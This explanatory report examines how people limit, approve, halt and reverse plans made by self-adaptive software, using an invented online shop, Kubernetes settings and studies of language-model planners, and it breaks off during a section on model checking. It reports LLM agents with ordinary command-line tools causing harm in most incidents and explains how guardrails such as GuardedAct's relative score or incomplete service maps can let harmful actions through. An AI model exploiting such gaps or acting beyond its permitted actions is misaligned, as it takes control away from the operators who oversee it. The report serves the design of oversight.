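# Human limits and powers of intervention over software that adapts itself

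## What is an adaptation plan, and where can a person step in?

Self-adaptive software changes itself while it runs. It measures its own condition and surroundings, works out what to change to keep meeting the goals people have set, and makes the change, often without anyone's prior approval. Cloud services that start extra servers when traffic rises are a familiar example, and researchers have also built battery-powered sensor networks and small drones that work this way. An adaptation plan is the ordered set of actions the software takes to change itself. People may limit these plans in advance, approve them, halt them or reverse them, but whether these interventions work depends a good deal on how the software is structured.

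### Two systems and a loop

Weyns (2020) notes in *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems* that the field has no agreed definition of a self-adaptive system, and he offers two principles. The first describes the system from outside: it handles changes in its environment, in itself and in its goals "without or with minimal required human intervention". The second describes it from inside, as two parts. The managed system does the work for the users, and the managing system observes the managed system, decides on changes to it and carries them out. De Lemos, Giese and colleagues (2013) make the same division in *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems*, under slightly different names. This division helps people keep control, because it should be possible to restrain the managing system, or switch it off, while the managed system continues to serve its users.

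An invented online shop, with invented numbers, can serve as an example. Its managed system consists of web servers that show pages and take orders, and a database with copies on several machines. Its managing system may add a server, remove one, restart one, or move a database copy to another machine. The owners have set two goals: the average page should load within half a second, and the servers should cost as little as possible.

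Most managing systems follow the MAPE-K loop, which *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) presents as four functions that share knowledge: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Suppose a sale starts at the shop on a Friday evening. The monitor collects load figures and response times. In lecture slides from IBM (2004), it also correlates raw events into "symptoms", so that ten thousand slow requests become a single finding that the servers are full. The analysis compares this with the goals, finds an average response time of 0.9 seconds against a target of 0.5, and determines that a change is needed. The planner turns that result into ordered steps, and the executor carries them out through effectors, the interfaces by which a program can alter the managed system. All four functions use the same goals, model of which machines exist and what they cost, and record of earlier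 measurements. The monitor then measures again, and the loop repeats.

A loop can also act before anything has gone wrong. Weyns calls a policy reactive if it responds to a broken goal and proactive if it anticipates one. With a proactive policy, the loop would add servers for the shop on Friday afternoon, while every page still loaded quickly, so an engineer glancing at the dashboard would find it harder to judge whether the plan made sense.

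### What a plan looks like

*Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, 2015) gives an example of a single adaptation step written in Stitch, a language for describing such repairs. The system collects readings from wind and solar plants, and the step switches on one more processing machine. Its condition is that an inactive machine is available. Its actions are to pick a machine, attach waiting devices to it up to a fixed maximum, and enable it. Its test of success is that every device now belongs to some machine. If more devices are waiting than one machine can hold, the step fails, which indicates that the system needs more machines.

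What remains is time. In slides on the same language, Garlan (2017) adds explicit delays, during which the effect of an action can show, and makes the choice of the next action depend on the effect observed. Put together, the shop's plan for Friday evening might look like this:

| Part of the plan | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Condition | Average response time above 0.5 seconds for three minutes, and spare machines available |
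| Actions, in order | Add two servers. If pages are still slow after the wait, move one database copy: create it on an idle machine, redirect traffic to it, delete the old one |
| Expected effect | Average response time below 0.5 seconds, at the cost of two more servers |
| Waiting time | Five minutes after adding the servers, before judging the result |

The waiting time matters because without it, the shop's loop would find the pages still slow after one minute and order two more servers, then two more. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, reports that several researchers count the lag between an action and its visible effect as a cost of adapting. The engineer on call can step in during those five minutes but could misjudge the plan, since a working plan and a failing one can look the same until the wait is over.

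Actions also differ in how easily they can be undone. Adding a server is easy to reverse, but deleting a database copy is not. Even removing a server needs care, because if it disappears in the middle of a checkout, the order may be lost. Weyns explains that the classic precaution is to change a part only in a quiescent state, when no activity is going on in it. He considers consistency during such changes a difficult problem in general. Anyone who stops a plan halfway faces the same problem, and rollback, the return to an earlier recorded state, helps only if a usable record exists.

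A plan may also fail. De Lemos and colleagues say a designer can provide for this by, for example, having the system try again, try another mechanism, or make new observations to correct its picture of itself. Their examples don't include calling a person, though the list is open-ended.

In some systems, a designer writes the strategies during development and the managing system only chooses among them. In others, a planner composes the plan at runtime, and lately that planner may be a language model. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites early studies that used language models to analyse a situation and generate adaptation plans, and to adjust configurations in response to faults. A language model could plausibly write the shop's plan from its logs and a description of its goals. The plan would have the same parts and go through the same effectors.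 An engineer could have reviewed a designer's strategy months earlier, but nobody would have read a plan composed at runtime, by a language model or any other planner, before Friday evening.

### Why the field began by removing people

In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, told the National Academy of Engineering in a speech that complexity was the obstacle to the next era of computing. IBM followed the speech with a manifesto in October. It named the programme autonomic computing, after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious attention. Computers were meant to regulate themselves in the same way, without their administrators' attention. In their survey of the field, Huebscher and McCann describe the aim as decreasing human involvement.

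The case for software that manages itself rested on cost, human error and speed. Ganek and Corbi (2003), in *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, quote an executive's rule of thumb that every dollar spent on storage requires nine more to manage it. They attribute about 40 percent of system outages to operator error, which they blame on systems that had become too difficult to understand and required people to make decisions in seconds. In November 2001, Irving Wladawsky-Berger, another IBM executive, described the solution as technology that gets the computing power it needs and "doesn't keep looking for human beings to step in".

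These figures warrant caution because Ganek and Corbi were introducing their own company's initiative, and much of their evidence comes from vendors and consultancies. The 40 percent figure also measures only how often operators caused an outage, not how often they prevented one, which one would need to know before removing the operator.

The programme was more gradual than its slogans, but it treated human approval as a temporary stage. Kephart and Chess expected automation first to gather information, then to advise, and only later to make and act on lower-level decisions, as people came to trust it. Ganek and Corbi laid out five levels of automation. At the third, the system recommends actions and the staff approve and initiate them. At the fourth, the system acts by itself while the staff manage its performance against service agreements. At the fifth, business policy governs the whole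 operation.

People kept the job at the top of that ladder, setting the goals. Kephart and Chess warned that autonomic systems would greatly reduce human errors but greatly magnify the consequences of any error in specifying goals. Such errors would also be hard to trace, because a policy affects the system only indirectly. If the shop's owner types 5 seconds where she meant 0.5, the managing system will remove servers to save money until the pages load slowly, and every step will be correct according to the goals it was given.

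A decade later the fully closed loop was still the norm. Cámara and colleagues describe the usual designs as ones that "eliminate human intervention from adaptation", and accept that these had worked in several fields. In their own sensor system, the automatic way to add capacity is faster but can only attach new devices to the new machines. A human operator can also redistribute the devices already attached, which makes better use of the equipment. This gives a reason besides safety to keep a person involved. Even so, Li and colleagues describe the loop as one that typically acts without human intervention, with people involved in some functions "if preferred".

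### Where a person can act

People can first step in before any plan exists, when they set goals and limits. In Weyns's account, changing a threshold may only require updating one value, whereas adding a goal means changing the managing system too. The shop's owner can quickly tighten the half-second target herself, but if she decides that energy use should count as well, she needs her engineers and probably some weeks.

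Once the planner has produced a plan, a person can approve or refuse it at an approval gate, where the plan waits before it runs. Weyns gives the example of a managing system that detects a possible threat and checks with a person before reconfiguring anything.

While the plan runs, a person can watch it and veto its remaining steps. On Friday evening, for example, they might let the two new servers start but forbid the database move.

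A person can go further by taking over and making the changes directly. *Establishing a Flexible Balance Between Humans and Autonomic Managers* (2004), UMBC ebiquity's notice of a talk about IBM's operator console, describes people who delegate activities to autonomic managers, keep oversight, and take back control.

Finally, people can review a plan after the system has carried it out. Kephart and Chess imagine an accounting system that upgrades itself with five new modules. Minutes later, its tests find faulty output in three of them. The system reverts to the old version, infers which module is to blame and sends a ticket to a developer. No person is involved until the developer receives the ticket, and by then the system has already undone the damage. Such a review can improve the next plan, but it can't change the current one or recover anything that plan has permanently deleted.

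Three common phrases describe what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the plan does not proceed until a person has decided. With a human on the loop, it proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, it runs with no person deciding or watching, though people may have set its goals and may read the logs later. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Mahdavi Hezavehi counts an operator as in the loop whenever they help perform any function of the managing system, and Cámara and colleagues include people who supply information the sensors miss or who carry out a change by hand. Under these definitions, a person can be in the loop without any say over whether the plan goes ahead, such as a technician who plugs in a server on the managing system's instructions.

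It also makes little sense to describe a whole system with one phrase, because a person's role can differ from one action to the next. The shop might add servers without supervision, restart them while an engineer watches, and move database copies only after she agrees.

### Safeguards and intervention rights

The shop's owners could decide that the managing system must never go below four servers. This is a safeguard, a limit that people set in advance and that binds the system without anyone having to act. A safeguard is a hard constraint if no gain can justify breaking it. The owners could also give the engineer on call a command that pauses any plan. This is an intervention right, a named person's power to approve, pause, change, stop or reverse a plan, with a technical means of making that power effective.

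The same situation can call for either a safeguard or an intervention right. Weyns considers a managing system that cannot find a configuration that meets its goals in the time available. The system may switch to a predefined fail-safe configuration, which is a safeguard, or let a stakeholder decide what to do, which is close to an intervention right. The safeguard works even when nobody is available, but it covers only what its designers foresaw. A person can respond to what nobody foresaw, provided she is there and able to act. Treating one as the other is a mistake, because an organization with many limits in place may still have nobody who can stop a ruinous plan that stays within all of them.

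A right to intervene requires authority, information, time and a working way to affect the system. A stop button, such as one the shop might put on the engineer's console, provides at most part of the last of these.

She may lack the authority to use it. If company rules require a manager's consent to halt anything during a sale, she has no right to do so on her own, even when the manager is at dinner.

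She may lack information. The console might show that servers are starting, but not which plan this is part of, which step comes next, or what effect the planner expected by now. Li and colleagues count transparency as a basic design principle for human-on-the-loop systems, because people cannot supervise effectively without it.

Even a well-informed engineer may have too little time to intervene. If the plan deletes the old database copy seconds after redirecting traffic, and the alert takes a minute to reach her phone, the copy is gone before she can veto the deletion. Cámara and colleagues list training, stress and fatigue among the factors that determine whether a person succeeds at a task and how long it takes. They write about people who carry out adaptations, but fatigue presumably also slows an engineer who is trying to stop one.

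The button may also not work as labeled. It might halt the planner while the executor keeps running the commands it already has. The console might run on one of the servers that the plan is restarting. Or the button might cancel the plan, but the monitor still detects slow pages, the analysis reaches the same conclusion, and the planner issues the same plan again a minute later.

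## How do people limit in advance what a plan may do?

If the loop issues the same bad plan every minute, an engineer who can veto it will eventually miss one because she has to sleep. A safeguard works even when nobody is awake, but someone has to write it before knowing what the plans will be.

In *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Diemert and Weber (2022) use an "adaptation model" that names the parameters of the managed system that the managing system may change, and can constrain their values. A constraint may link parameters, so that one has to stay above some value whenever another does. They call an adaptation safe if neither the configuration it leads to nor any action on the way there contributes to a hazard. The intermediate actions are easy to overlook. A plan that deletes one of the shop's two database copies before creating a new one begins and ends with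 two copies, but leaves the shop with only one for some minutes.

Here is how the shop's owners might use the common kinds of limit, with invented values:

| Limit | In the shop | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of permitted actions | Add, remove or restart a server; move a database copy | A step nobody has examined, such as wiping a disk to free space |
| Minimum and maximum values | Between 4 and 20 servers | Saving money until the shop stops working, or a huge bill after a false reading |
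| Limit on the rate of change | Remove at most two servers a minute | A wrong decision taking full effect before anyone notices |
| Protected resources | Payment records are off limits | Losses that no rollback can repair |
| Time window | No database moves from Friday noon to Monday morning | Risky work when traffic is high and few staff are around |
| Budget | At most $300 a day for extra servers | Many small, reasonable purchases adding up |
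| Restricted credentials | The managing system's account cannot delete backups | A faulty planner doing what the other limits forbid |

Credentials matter because they enforce limits outside the planner. A bug in the planner can skip a list of permitted actions that exists only in the planner's own code. But if the managing system's account lacks permission to delete backups, the storage system rejects any command to delete them, whatever the planner has computed.

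### Settings in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running applications across many machines, has several of these limits built in. It runs programs in pods. For present purposes a pod is one running copy of a program, and a node is a machine that hosts pods. Its autoscaler is a small managing system, which by default compares a measurement, such as processor use, with a target every 15 seconds. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives the formula, in which the brackets mean rounding up:

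desired copies = ⌈current copies × current value ÷ target value⌉

With eight copies at 90 percent processor use and a target of 60, the autoscaler calculates that it needs twelve. If a faulty sensor reports 600 percent, which is possible because the percentage is relative to the processing power each copy has requested, the formula gives 80. The default settings let the number of copies double every 15 seconds, so the autoscaler could order all 80 within a minute. With a configured maximum of 20, it stops at 20. Red Hat's *Chapter 4. HorizontalPodAutoscaler [autoscaling/v2]* lists the maximum as a required field, but not the minimum, so whoever sets up an autoscaler has to choose an upper limit.

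By default, the autoscaler can add copies without delay but waits before removing them. It looks back over the last five minutes and uses the highest number of copies it computed in that time, so a short lull in traffic doesn't cause any removals. If the lull lasts longer than five minutes, the autoscaler can remove every copy above the minimum in one step.

An owner who wants an application to shrink more slowly can set rate policies, for example four copies a minute or 10 percent a minute, whichever is larger. In Kubernetes's example, an application with these limits has to shrink from 80 copies to 10. It loses eight copies in the first minute and eight in the second (7.2, rounded up), and from 40 downwards it loses four at a time. The whole reduction takes fourteen steps, or roughly a quarter of an hour. If the decision to shrink was wrong, the engineer on call has that long to notice.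 Amazon Web Services also announced a rate limit after its 2025 outage.

When an owner has set two rate policies, the autoscaler by default follows the one that permits the larger change. An engineer who adds a limit of five copies a minute to an existing 10 percent rule therefore changes nothing for an application with 80 copies, which can still lose eight. For the lower limit to apply, she must also set the autoscaler to choose the smaller change. She can also switch off scaling in one direction, which may be better on an evening when nobody wants the shop to lose capacity.

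In Kubernetes, a disruption budget protects an application by limiting evictions of its copies. *Specifying a Disruption Budget for your Application* gives the example of a coordination service with `minAvailable: 2`. If that service has three copies, Kubernetes refuses any request to evict one that would leave fewer than two healthy. The limit can also be a percentage, which Kubernetes rounds up to a whole number of copies. If half of seven copies must stay available, Kubernetes requires four, which is slightly stricter than the rule. But rounding up loosens a limit on how many copies may be unavailable. For an application with a single copy, a limit of 30 percent unavailable allows an eviction that takes down the whole application.

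A disruption budget also limits only evictions. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* warns that deleting a pod directly bypasses the budget, and so does a hardware failure. The budget therefore restrains a managing system only if that system evicts pods and never deletes them. The sure way to prevent deletions is to deny the system permission to delete pods.

### Why a score is not a limit

Many managing systems choose between plans by means of a utility function, a formula that turns everything the owners care about into one number. Suppose the shop rates each plan for performance and for cost on scales from 0 to 1, where a higher cost score means a cheaper plan, and computes

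U = 0.8 × performance + 0.2 × cost score

The owners also want at least two database copies at all times. Making this a hard constraint changes the planner's task to maximising U(p) over plans p, subject to g(p) ≤ 0, where g(p) is two minus the number of copies that plan p leaves. A plan that leaves one copy has g(p) = 1, so it is not allowed.

| | Performance | Cost score | U | Copies left | g |
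|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| Plan B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 2 | 0 |

Plan A has the higher utility. If the owners subtract a penalty of 0.05 from any plan that leaves too few copies, A still scores higher, by 0.79 to 0.74. The hard constraint rules out A, leaving B, no matter how fast A makes the pages.

A larger penalty would have worked too. Anything above 0.10 is enough in this case, but next week's plan may gain more by dropping a copy, and nobody knows in advance how much more. Since U lies between 0 and 1, a penalty above 1 ensures that a plan that keeps two copies always scores higher than one that doesn't. An owner who sets the penalty that high has more or less written a hard constraint.

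A penalised score and a constraint still differ when no plan meets the limit. Say a disk fails on Friday evening and leaves the shop with one copy. Creating another takes ten minutes, so every plan, including doing nothing, leaves the shop below the limit for at least that long. With the penalised score, the managing system still ranks the plans and picks one. The constrained problem has no solution, so unless the designers have provided a fallback, the system may do nothing when it most needs to create a copy. One remedy is to reword the constraint so that no plan may reduce the number of copies below two, which forbids plan A but allows the repair.

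Utility functions are still useful, because page speed and server cost trade off against each other. A hard limit of 0.5 seconds would rule out a plan that achieves 0.51 seconds at half the price, so the owners should probably keep their list of hard constraints short.

### Writing down what may bend

In *RELAX*, Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues proposed a language that helps engineers sort requirements by whether they must always hold. Engineers usually write requirements as sentences with "shall", which allow no exceptions. With RELAX, the engineer asks whether each of these requirements must always hold. If it must, it is an invariant and she leaves it unchanged. Otherwise she notes which conditions in the environment could prevent it from being met, which sensors would detect them, and which other requirements depend on it. If the uncertainty is serious, she rewrites the sentence with an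 operator such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE or AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO.

The main example is a smart home for Mary, a 65-year-old widow with high blood pressure. The requirement that her fridge detect and communicate with food packages is loosened to AS MANY food packages AS POSSIBLE. According to the note on dependencies, this will make her diet plans worse but will save energy and leave more capacity for responding to an emergency. For the shop, the two-copy rule would stay an invariant, and pages would load in a time AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO half a second.

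The operators have an exact meaning. SHALL φ translates into AG φ, a temporal logic formula that is true when φ holds in every state of every possible future. The flexible operators use fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree, from 0 to 1. In the paper's example, the number 2.0 belongs fully to "roughly two", numbers below 1.5 or above 2.5 don't belong at all, and those in between belong partly. Likewise, a page time of 0.5 seconds would satisfy the shop's relaxed requirement fully, and 0.7 seconds only partly.

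A relaxed requirement can guide a choice between plans but can never rule one out. Under the definitions of the flexible operators, the degree to which a requirement is satisfied can fall but never reaches zero, and Whittle and colleagues acknowledge that AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE technically permits any later time. They call Mary's minimum liquid intake life-critical, yet they relax it, adding only that the system must ensure it EVENTUALLY. Because EVENTUALLY sets no deadline, an engineer would want to add an invariant that specifies a number of hours. The evidence for the method is also modest, consisting mainly of one case study of a written concept for such a home, in which the researchers played the people who would decide which requirements may be relaxed.

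A RELAX specification is a document for people who build systems. To make a running system obey such decisions, administrators can use policy languages, in which they write rules that a program interprets. The simplest rules have the form "if this condition holds, then take this action". Two standards bodies, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the Distributed Management Task Force, jointly specified the best-known architecture, in which one component decides what the stored policies require and another, on the device itself, enforces the decision. The shop might have the rule "if a plan deletes a database copy and fewer than three exist, then refuse it". The owners could change "three" to "four" without rewriting or restarting the managing system. Kubernetes' disruption budget works similarly. It is a nine-line file that an application's owner can write without changing the software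 that enforces it.

The hard part is turning the owners' intentions into rules. For example, someone has to translate "Never lose an order" into statements about database copies, restarts and checkout sessions, and may leave one out.

### Seven actions for a language model

The closed list matters more when the planner is built on a language model, because such a planner can write commands that no designer thought of. It also makes mistakes. In *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tried four prototype agents, each using a different interface, on three kinds of virtual machine update. Three agents succeeded in about two thirds of attempts and the fourth in one third. This was a small trial of early prototypes, and current models would presumably do better.

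Limiting actions by name isn't enough, as one of Yang and colleagues' tasks shows. Microsoft's Azure cloud sells "standard" virtual machines and cheaper "spot" ones. To change a machine from one type to the other, Azure destroys it and creates a new one, even though the change looks like an edit to a single attribute. A list of permitted actions that includes "change type" therefore also permits a deletion. Yang and colleagues propose guardrails that would check an agent's program against formally stated policies and restrict its access rights, but they had not yet built them.

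*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) presents and tests a system built around a closed list. The system repairs applications made of many small services that call one another. Even a restart is risky in such applications. In traffic records from the Chinese company Alibaba, restarting one service affects a median of eight services and a maximum of 177.

The planner, which uses the language model GPT-4, has no access to the usual command-line tools. It can write plans only from seven actions:

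- restart a service
- drain traffic away from a service
- restore that traffic
- cut off a failing dependency
- cap the rate of requests
- change the number of copies
- return a configuration to its previous state

The actions a plan may use are typed, meaning that each takes a target and parameters in a fixed form and has a specified way to recover if it fails. For example, the system can safely repeat a restart, and it can undo adding three copies by removing three. A plan that drains traffic must include a later step to restore it. Irreversible actions, such as deleting a database table, are not allowed.

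A small trusted program, the microkernel, stands between the planner and the running services. It checks that the planner has permission for each action, that the target is within the permitted scope, that no other plan is already using the same resource, and that the plan stays within the rate limits. If a check fails, the microkernel returns the specific reason, and the planner may revise its plan, with up to three attempts. A second language-model agent then reviews the accepted plan and can reject it.

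An ordinary algorithm that uses no language model sets the permitted scope. It reads records of which services have called each other, works out which ones have to restart together, and caps the group at 30. A service with more than 20 callers must have its traffic drained before it restarts.

Bindschaedler counted an action as harmful if it made response times or error rates more than 10 percent worse for more than 30 seconds. He tested three versions of the system, first on 100 simulated incidents each and then on small demonstration applications into which he injected faults:

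| Version | Harm in simulation | Harm in live tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary command-line tools | 77% | 90% of 30 incidents |
| Seven actions and microkernel | 24% | 0 of 30 |
| The same, with the reviewing agent | 4% | 0 of 50, and 0 of 10 on a second application |

The striking live results come from small samples. Finding no harm in 30 incidents is consistent with a true harm rate of up to 12 percent, and finding none in 10 is consistent with a rate of up to 31 percent. The applications had ten and eight services and carried about 30 requests a second, far fewer than a busy online shop handles. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model might do less damage with the ordinary tools, which would narrow the gap.

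The paper gives too little attention to the 24 percent in its simulation. A restart is a permitted action, but restarting the wrong service at the wrong time still does harm. A closed list can't rule out a foolish plan built from the same actions as a sensible one. The reviewing agent, itself a language model, brought the figure down from 24 to 4 percent. Bindschaedler argues that the design does not require anyone to trust the agents, because safety comes from the typed actions and the microkernel. In his own simulation, that is true of most of the improvement, but the rest depended on the reviewing agent. He also warns that he calibrated the simulation's model of harm to the agents' behaviour, so we can't infer much about real incidents from either figure.

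The added safety slows recovery for some services. The language models need about 13 seconds per incident. Services that receive traffic from outside recovered in 73 seconds, compared with 75 with Kubernetes' automatic restart. The others took 23 seconds, compared with 10.

### Conflicts, gaps and blocked repairs

Limits can contradict each other. A program can find some contradictions before anything runs. Red Hat, for instance, specifies that an autoscaler's maximum may not be lower than its minimum. Other contradictions appear only in operation. The shop's owners could require twelve servers during a sale and cap extra spending at $300 a day, and both rules could be met for years until the price of a server rose. No plan would then satisfy both, and the managing system would have to determine within seconds which rule takes priority.

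People usually rank the rules beforehand in case they conflict. The owners might put the safety of the data first, then keeping the shop open, then cost, so the software could exceed the spending cap to keep the shop open during the sale. Kubernetes has some rankings built in. If processor use and memory use call for different numbers of copies, the autoscaler takes the larger number, up to the maximum. If two disruption budgets cover the same pod, Kubernetes blocks all evictions of it, which is safe but also stops legitimate ones. The Kubernetes project advises most users to avoid overlapping budgets.

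Ranking the rules doesn't help with a danger that no rule covers. A managing system could restart the shop's servers one after another all night, within every limit, and interrupt a few checkouts each time. A list of forbidden actions allows anything the designers overlooked, while a closed list of permitted actions blocks it, including a repair nobody thought of. Whittle and colleagues object to listing alternatives in advance because a system that may do only what its designers listed cannot adapt in ways they did not anticipate. They would specify the outcomes and leave the actions open, whereas Bindschaedler specifies the permitted actions. Specifying the actions looks safer for a planner that makes confident mistakes, at least when the actions are hard to undo. The two approaches also combine well, because a rule about outcomes, such as requiring two database copies, can catch a harmful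 sequence of individually permitted actions.

The microkernel also depends on complete monitoring data. When the monitoring keeps only half of its records, the algorithm detects just 46 percent of the connections between services and may set the permitted scope too small. A plan can then pass every check and still restart a service without the others that need to restart with it. Keeping more records would help, as do the cap of 30 services and the compulsory draining of busy ones, but the microkernel cannot correct a wrong scope.

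Conditions may change after a plan has passed its checks. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, put a policy layer between a robot's planner and its motors and ran 1,000 randomised trials in simulation. The layer intercepted 96 percent of unauthorised actions, and rival methods that filter actions beforehand did equally well. But when conditions drifted during a task, the filters detected none of the resulting violations, while the layer, which also monitors execution, detected 61 percent. Model checking can widen what an advance check covers by exploring the states a plan could lead to, but testing a limit only at the start gives little assurance that the plan will stay within it later.

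Practitioners' main objection to limits is that they get in the way of repairs. The Kubernetes documentation gives an example with three machines and an application of three copies, at least two of which must stay available. An administrator wants to fix an operating system bug by restarting each machine with a new version. She empties the first machine, but when she tries to empty the second, which now hosts two copies, Kubernetes evicts one and blocks the eviction of the other. The remaining machines have no room for a replacement, so the number of available copies never returns to three and the upgrade stops until she adds a machine. A limit that permits no disruption at all is worse, because the attempt to empty the machine then never finishes.

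A disruption budget can also block the removal of a broken program. If a program crashes every time it starts, its copies never count as healthy, so the application never has as many healthy copies as the budget requires, and by default Kubernetes refuses to evict the broken ones. Kubernetes (2023) announced an experimental setting, `AlwaysAllow`, that lets an administrator evict unhealthy copies regardless of the budget. The setting is now a standard feature, and the documentation for version 1.36 recommends it. But the old behaviour is still the default, so the problem remains unless the owner changes the setting.

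`AlwaysAllow` is an exception that the designers could describe in advance. For exceptions they can't describe in advance, designers usually provide an emergency exception that a particular person controls. Bindschaedler's microkernel blocks irreversible actions unless an operator authorises them through a separate channel, an arrangement that engineers call "break-glass". Kubernetes has a simpler option for an application that runs as a single copy and that nobody should stop without asking. The owner sets a budget of zero disruptions and agrees with the cluster's operator that the operator will call first. When the operator calls, the owner prepares for downtime, deletes the budget to signal that the work can start, and creates it again afterwards.

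While the exception lasts, this turns a safeguard into an intervention right, with the weaknesses of both. The owner may be asleep when the operator calls, or she may forget to restore the budget, and then the next plan will run without that limit. The agreement to call first is also only between two people, so an operator in a hurry can still delete the pod directly, as can a managing system with the same permissions. It therefore matters who may edit the limits as well as who may set them aside.

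## How is a plan checked before it runs, and how long does the check hold?

A plan can respect every limit and still be wrong for the evening on which it runs. Removing two servers does no harm at three in the morning but may be costly in the middle of a sale. So engineers also have the software examine each plan against the current situation before the executor starts. The main methods, from weakest to strongest, are these:

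| Method | What it establishes | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Certain facts held when the program looked | The designer's choice of facts, and working sensors |
| Simulation | The plan did no serious harm in the runs tried | A copy that behaves like the real system |
| Probabilistic model checking | The chance of failure, over everything that can happen in a model, is small enough | The model's states and probabilities |
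| Verified fallback controller | A proven backup can take over in time, whatever the plan does | A model of how fast things can go wrong, and a reliable switch |

A fallback controller can protect against a plan that the other methods have wrongly passed, because it doesn't evaluate the plan.

### Preconditions

A precondition is a statement that must be true before an action may start. Before deleting a database copy, the shop's managing system could check that at least three copies exist. The check takes milliseconds, but it covers only what its writer thought of. If two plans run at once, both checks may correctly count three copies before either plan deletes one, and the shop ends up with a single copy.

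Diemert and Weber use an imaginary water heater to explain when such conditions are necessary. Its managing system retunes the temperature controller. Water that leaves the heater above 90 °C for more than two seconds counts as a hazard. If engineers have shown before installation that each of ten controller settings is safe wherever the heater may operate, the software only has to confirm that it has picked one of the ten.

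Some settings may be safe only under certain conditions. In the paper's example, setting 9 heats aggressively, which suits a fast inflow colder than 2 °C. The managing system measures the inflow for an extended period and switches to setting 9 only if the measurements show, with high statistical confidence, that the water is consistently cold and fast. It also keeps a record of this condition, because the proof of safety no longer holds if the supply turns warm.

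In other designs nobody can list the settings beforehand, such as when the managing system may install any of a vast number of neural networks as the controller. Diemert and Weber would run each candidate through simulated scenarios. They accept that some doubt about its safety will remain, so they would keep measuring after the change. If the outflow spent more than a minute of the past hour within 5 percent of the limit, the heater would reset its controller.

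### Simulation

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardedAct, a system that simulates repairs a language model proposes for a failing application. The model may choose only from a few typed actions, such as restarting a service or rolling back a configuration. GuardedAct tries each proposed action in a digital twin, a simplified replica with small stand-in programs in place of the real services. It replays the last five minutes of measurements, applies the action to the stand-in for the target service, and follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds.

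From this it calculates a blast radius. A service counts as degraded while its error rate is more than five percentage points above its earlier level, or while its slowest responses take over 50 percent longer than before. For all services within three calls of the target, GuardedAct multiplies the service's traffic, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the share of the minute during which it was degraded, and adds up the results:

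B = sum of (traffic × share of time degraded)

Suppose restarting the shop's login service would degrade the checkout (traffic 0.5) for 12 of the 60 seconds and the search page (traffic 0.8) for 3 seconds. Then B = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14.

GuardedAct combines this figure with r, a score for how easily someone can undo that type of action. Cai and colleagues set r at 0.90 for rolling back a configuration and at 0.10 for a restart. The result is the rollback confidence:

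RC = 1 − (B ÷ largest B among the proposed actions) × (1 − r)

An action runs automatically if RC is at least 0.6, and otherwise goes to a person. Cai and colleagues tested the system on a demonstration social network with 30 pods. They injected five kinds of fault, 100 times each:

| | Language model alone | Typed actions, no simulation | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within five minutes | 64% | 78% | 87.4% |
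| Healthy services degraded by the repair | 25.6% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average time to recover | 59.6 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 35% |

The simulation added an average of 8.2 seconds per action, which seems a reasonable delay for so much less damage. But the gate also kept about a third of the actions from running automatically, so simulation alone doesn't explain the improvement. The results for the gate are hard to reconcile. Removing it lowered recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points, yet loosening its threshold from 0.6 to 0.3, which lets nearly everything through, raised recovery to 94 percent.

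A more serious weakness is that the formula compares each action only with the others on the list. If the worst proposal for the shop has a blast radius of 0.40, the restart of the login service gets RC = 1 − 0.35 × 0.9, or about 0.69, and runs automatically. If the language model had proposed nothing worse than that restart, the same simulated harm would give it an RC of 0.10, and a person would have to decide. And since RC can never fall below r, rolling back a configuration always scores at least 0.90 and runs automatically, however much harm the twin predicts.

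The twin also depends on a complete map of which services call which, and on a correct diagnosis. If the diagnosis names the wrong service, restarting that service may look harmless in the twin, in which case GuardedAct will restart it.

*Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025) describes MAPLE-K, a loop for self-adaptive robots that the European project RoboSAPIENS is developing. Between planning and execution, it adds a stage called Legitimate, which verifies and validates the plan's safety. The loop specifies when the check happens but not how, so engineers could use tests, simulations or formal proofs. The robots also differ a good deal. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026), they include a fleet of mobile robots that keep adjusting their paths around moving obstacles. A check lasting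 several seconds would presumably come too late for that fleet.

The Legitimate stage also needs testing. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) describes a way to alter a vessel's route that should trigger an adaptation, so that engineers can see whether the planner selects a suitable one and whether Legitimate verifies it properly. The project was still building the loop into its robots when the paper was written.

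In any check by trial runs, a robot can pass because it is safe or because the tests are too easy. To tell how good the tests are, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *UAMTERS*, impair the neural networks in a robot's vision software by switching off random neurons while it runs, then measure how well each set of tests exposes the impairment. In three robotic case studies with seven networks, their measures distinguished the quality of eight test sets better than traditional measures did. A team that relies on simulation could test its own scenarios in the same way, by feeding the check some plans the team knows to be bad.

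### Model checking at run time

A probabilistic model checker works through every course of events that a model allows and computes how likely each outcome is, whereas a simulation covers only the runs somebody tried. The model consists of states, such as "new copy created", and the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

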